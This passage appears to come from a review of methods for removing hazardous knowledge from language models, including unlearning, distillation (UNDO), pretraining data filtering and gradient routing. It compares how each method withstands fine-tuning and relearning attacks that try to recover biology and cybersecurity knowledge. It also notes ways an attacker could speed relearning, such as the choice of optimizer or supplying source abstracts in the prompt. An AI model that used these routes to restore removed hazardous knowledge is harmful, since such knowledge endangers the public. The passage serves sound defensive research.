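On its own, MCU gains at most four points here, while CIR gains 12 to 29. Adding MCU to CIR removes another 3 to 9 points. On the two WMDP subjects, this advantage was slightly larger when the researchers matched the accuracy of CIR with and without MCU before the attack.

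SAM looks better combined with CIR than it did with gradient ascent. On cybersecurity, CIR with SAM ended three points below CIR with MCU and kept slightly more general ability. This result appears only in an appendix, and the paper's main results table marks MCU's 31.6 as the best score. The appendix also gives MLP Breaking with SAM the same five numbers for cybersecurity and for dates, which is probably a copying error.

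The test sets are too small for any one of these gaps to be strong evidence. The researchers used 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and a fifth of each is about 41 and 29. Scoring 41 answers as right or wrong would give a margin of error of up to 15 points, and averaging probabilities instead narrows this by an unknown amount. The consistency of the results is better evidence, since adding MCU to CIR reduced the rebound in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of facts. On Qwen3 8B, however, the attack still brought cybersecurity accuracy to 36.4 per cent.

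A control experiment supports the claim about dominant directions. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random directions left cybersecurity accuracy after the attack at 36.9 and 37.6 per cent respectively, no better than CIR alone. The method also depends on treating the average activation separately. Without this step, biology accuracy recovered to 35.4 per cent, worse than with CIR alone.

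The researchers also tried an attack aimed at their own method. The attacker had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on the known facts. Accuracy with MCU reached 28.7 per cent on cybersecurity and 28.0 per cent on biology. They call this attack a strictly stronger threat, but it recovered less on cybersecurity than the ordinary attack did.

### Whether the information is gone

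According to the explanation for MCU, the method delays relearning. In the example above, 100 times as many steps would reverse 99 per cent of the change along the minor direction too. The CIR researchers similarly attribute its forgetting to weight changes that relearning undoes slowly "under a limited budget".

Their second argument for permanence is that different training examples push the weights the same way along dominant directions, while their pushes cancel along minor ones, so no amount of training on related facts could rebuild the original activations. If that is right, MCU would resist this kind of attack indefinitely, although another kind might still extract the knowledge that remains. Both arguments treat the model as approximately linear, which is more accurate for small weight changes than for long attacks.

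The delay may also depend on the attacker's optimizer. The formula for CIR assumes ordinary gradient descent, which moves slowly where the loss curves gently, and other optimizers rescale their steps. Choi and colleagues use such an optimizer for unlearning. If a weight matrix W has gradient G, and G factors into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, their update is

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Dropping the singular values Σ from the update makes its steps equally large in weak and strong directions. This lowered recovery on TOFU for all three unlearning losses tested, and it may move the activations further from the original. But an attacker could use the same update to speed up relearning along the minor directions that MCU relies on. Running the relearning attack with several optimizers would show whether the protection works only against a slow one.

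The tests of the four main methods differ too much for their scores to be ranked against one another. Utility in the table means the loss relative to the original model, except for the image classifiers, where it is relative to the never-exposed model.

| Method | Data given to the attacker | Longest attack | Never-exposed model | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, in the outside test | 80 per cent of the forgotten questions | 100 passes | None | Under 1 point of MMLU with MLP Breaking and CIR, up to 13 with other losses |
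| Weight-space penalty | Retain set and up to 100 forgotten pictures | 10 passes | Yes | 3.6 points of accuracy on new photographs |
| JensUn | Unrelated data, the retain set, or two of five forgotten subjects | 1,000 steps | None | 2 points of MMLU, 4 on related questions |
| MCU with MLP Breaking and CIR | 80 per cent of the forgotten questions | 100 passes | None | 0.4 to 1.3 points of MMLU |

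Only the weight-space penalty was compared with a never-exposed model, which is the comparison that could show removal. It came within about ten points of that model, in image classifiers that could be retrained on almost all their data. For MCU, chance is a reasonable substitute baseline. Assuming a model without the facts would score 25 per cent, the attack recovered about a fifth of the gap on cybersecurity, a seventh on dates and almost nothing on biology. The biology result is consistent with the model having lost the facts, but a model that needed a longer attack might give similar figures.

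Researchers who did not design SAM or CIR have tested both, though they were promoting a method of their own. The results above for MCU, JensUn and the weight-space penalty come from the teams that proposed them. Chen and colleagues tested the reasoning behind the penalty on language models and found distance a poor guide, but they did not test the penalty itself. A useful outside test of MCU or JensUn would pretrain one model with invented facts and another without them, then attack both with the same search over learning rates and optimizers.

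## Building new weights without the knowledge

SAM, JensUn and MCU all start from weights that already contain the forbidden knowledge. A developer can instead train a new model that is never exposed to it, but the training takes a lot of computation and the unwanted text is hard to find. People turned to unlearning because of these two obstacles.

### Distilling an unlearned model

When Lee and colleagues trained students to copy a never-exposed model, the student with random starting weights relearned the knowledge as slowly as its teacher. A developer who had a never-exposed model would not need a student, so the researchers' practical version, unlearn-and-distill, uses an unlearned model as the teacher. The developer applies a standard unlearning method, creates a model of the same design with random weights, and trains it to match the unlearned model's output probabilities on the pretraining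 text.

The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it does not pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without affecting those outputs. The training text can include the forbidden material, because the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next word. On a Korean page, for example, it learns to predict Korean as badly as the teacher does. The developer therefore does not have to sort the pretraining text and needs labelled examples only for the unlearning step. These examples made up less than 0.01 per cent of the data.

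Lee and colleagues tried this on their two earlier tasks, forgetting Korean and forgetting multiplication and division. They made the teachers with gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy, which trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, even at the attacker's best learning rate, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered text. RMU gave the weakest result, on arithmetic. Its teacher had kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right. The maximum entropy teacher scored 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division.

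A teacher can still leak a fact through its outputs. If unlearning makes the true answer conspicuously unlikely, a student that copies the teacher's probabilities learns which answer to avoid. Unlearning toward maximum entropy should be safer, because equal probabilities don't reveal which answer is true. Lee and colleagues tested a language and a skill, not individual facts, so their results give little evidence of how much leaks this way.

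### UNDO

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces the cost by damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights like those a new model starts with. The coefficient α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β scales N. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 per cent of its value and gains 6 per cent of a random one. With both at 1, the weights are entirely random. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned model until it regains 95 per cent of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

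Raising α made the repaired model harder to attack but made the repair take longer. Resistance improved noticeably at α = 0.2 on Korean, but only at about 0.55 on arithmetic. The value of β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and labels for 0.01 per cent of the data. SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection under the same 500-step attack.

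The compute figure compares the number of training steps with that of a filtered run. It leaves out the original model's pretraining and the compute needed to run the teacher at each distillation step. The models were also very small.

Results were weaker when Lee and colleagues removed WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a published Google model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning after both maximum entropy and RMU, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU, the general exam. Overall, UNDO balanced resistance and general ability about as well as the competing methods.

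Lee and colleagues attribute the Gemma result to the short repair. Google pretrained the model on two trillion tokens, and they had the resources to distill on only 300 million, or 0.015 per cent of that. In the small experiments, repairing a model at α = 0.6 took about 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. With so little repair, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 55 per cent to 49 per cent at α = 0.25, 37 per cent at 0.35, and 25 per cent, which is chance, at 0.6. They therefore had to use 0.25, a setting that had done little in the arithmetic experiments. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it at α = 0.6 would take hundreds of billions of tokens.

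### Filtering the pretraining text

The most direct approach is to delete the unwanted documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this at a larger scale than the distillation experiments, training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They targeted the biology knowledge that WMDP measures.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, and any document with at least two of these terms was flagged. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this check. In the second, a small classifier read each flagged document and decided whether to remove it. The more heavily filtered of the two models was trained without the classifier stage, so every flagged document was removed, 8.4 per cent of the main pretraining set. For the other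 model, the classifier was used only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9 per cent to about 5. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the same hazardous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models protected either by circuit breaking, which trains adapters to push the activations on harmful text away from their original directions, or by circuit breaking with adversarial training added. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, and O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering outperformed existing post-training methods by more than an order of magnitude.

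The difference between the models was even clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains little virology. This fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

Filtering did not appear to reduce general ability, measured on MMLU without its biology subjects and on tests of common sense and reading. This is good evidence for models of modest ability, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the standard WMDP biology questions, well short of what comparable models achieve. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on that test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options. In the second format, the filtered models scored at chance before the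 attack.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so combining it with filtering defended against more attacks than either method alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, although anyone who can find the right paper already has much of the information.

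They also tried mixing deliberately false biology into the end of training, expecting it to make the models even more resistant. This often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because it exposed them to the subject's vocabulary and helped them guess.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large attack in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training text is harder to obtain than compute, since producing the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000.

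### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering removes text that some users legitimately need, and the model learns freely from any document the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems by controlling which weights learn from which text.

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that unwanted text mainly changes a chosen region of the network. They add extra neurons to some layers, route the gradients from unwanted text to them during training, and delete them afterwards. A short round of training on permitted text then repairs the damage from the deletion.

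The first test used a model with 28 million weights and a set of children's stories. The model had to forget the fifth of the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When every such story was labelled, a model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after a correction for its general damage. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, though it also hurt performance on the other stories.

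Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict forest stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. This reduces the errors on those stories, so training teaches the rest of the network less about the subject.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured absorption directly. In each layer they reserve one of 32 attention heads and a few dozen neurons for the unwanted subject. When training on text labelled as unwanted, they update only the reserved weights. For some of the permitted text, they switch the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. They train the whole network as usual on the remaining text, then set the reserved weights to zero at the end.

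The test used a model with 64 million weights that was trained on stories in English and Spanish and had to lose its Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish left unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. Afterwards its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 per cent as many. A filter that missed the same fifth would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The method's leakage also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

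In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The method needed about 5 per cent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance, and it resisted relearning about as well as filtering did (first column of the table below). Some of its early advantage over filtering may come from general damage to the model. To check this, they compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, and the relearning curves converged in the later stages of the attack.

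Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use the idea to get several models from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics. A company could keep the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else. One run supports five combinations of subjects, whereas filtering the training data would require training five separate models.

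Each score is the share of ordinary training that would have given the same loss. On invented stories, GRAM scored 0.95 for topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for filtering. For one topic it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and both suppressed the removed subjects more strongly as the models grew.

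Even with its modules deleted, GRAM differs from a model never trained on the restricted text, because in the experiments on virology and the other real subjects, that text also updated the shared weights half of the time. The fine-tuning attack used 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, and GRAM withstood it about as well as filtering did and much better than unlearning after training. O'Brien and colleagues' attack was about 600 times as long, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

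### How quickly a filtered model learns the subject

A model that was never exposed to a subject can still learn it, and the speed varies greatly between experiments. The table shows how many million tokens of text on the removed subject each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model with no fine-tuning.

| Model attacked | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
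|---|---|---|
| Documents on the subject filtered out | 85 | 0.10 |
| Related subjects filtered out too | 92 | – |
| Single words filtered out | – | 0.23 |
| RMU | 13 | 0.15 |
| Reserved weights deleted | 92 | – |
| Gradient ascent during pretraining | – | 2.09 |

The second column comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, who removed the most medical fifth of a corpus of educational web pages. A filtered model then caught up after 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel. (Their RMU figure is for a model that they had already filtered, which is why it is higher than the one for filtering alone.)

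The difference between the columns probably has more to do with what recovery was measured against than with the models. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology from the same encyclopedia that supplied the test, and the filtered models needed over 60 per cent of that amount to match it. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model learned its medicine from web pages, while the attack and the test both used research papers. A little training on the vocabulary and style of such papers may lower the loss as much as all the missing web pages would have.

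The token count also ignores how much the unfiltered model would have improved with the same training. Still, it suggests that filtering a broad subject out of a small model may delay an attacker with the right text very little. Rosati and colleagues' attack raises a similar concern for a larger model, since the filtered version learned the attacker's own questions nearly as quickly as the unfiltered one.

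Glarou and Jaggi's remedy is to add one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 steps of pretraining on the filtered corpus. In the largest model, this raised the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needed about 20-fold, with almost no loss on general text but some extra damage to biology. The model then learns medicine more slowly than one that never saw the medical text, so the method adds a delay to the filter's effect rather than bringing the model closer to a never-exposed one. The delay also wears off. After about 16 million tokens of the attack, the model did as well on medical questions as one trained with word-level filtering.

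### Imperfect filters and inferred knowledge

Any filter has to trade off missing hazardous documents against removing harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. They worry that this trade-off gets worse with scale, because research on data poisoning suggests that a roughly constant number of bad documents can influence a model of any size.

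Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more optimistic. They filtered medicine out of the training data for models whose sizes spanned a hundredfold range. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, and it tolerated noisy labels when there was enough pretraining compute. Removing single words instead of whole documents reduced medical ability by the same amount and did less harm to other abilities. In their largest models, removing words slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute. Their evidence bears more directly on ordinary knowledge than the poisoning results do, since a poisoner chooses documents for their effect on the model.

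Even a perfect filter can't remove what a model can infer from the remaining text. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is general biology. Deleting only the texts about weapons might leave enough to reconstruct the rest, and deleting general biology would make the model useless for biologists. A wider filter may also gain little. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, increased the number of steps needed to relearn biology only from 325 to 350, and the model was worse at all the neighbouring subjects. Facts that nobody could guess, such as a random person's birthday, can't be reconstructed from other knowledge.

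Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that this is because answering questions about virology requires precise facts from a small number of documents, while being rude or attempting a harmful request requires no precise knowledge.

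Filtering the training data adds little compute if the developer chooses it before pretraining. Once a model exists, filtering, gradient routing and GRAM all require pretraining again, because they have to be applied from the start. UNDO is the only method here that reuses an existing model, and Lee and colleagues matched a filtered model with it only at 300 million weights or fewer.
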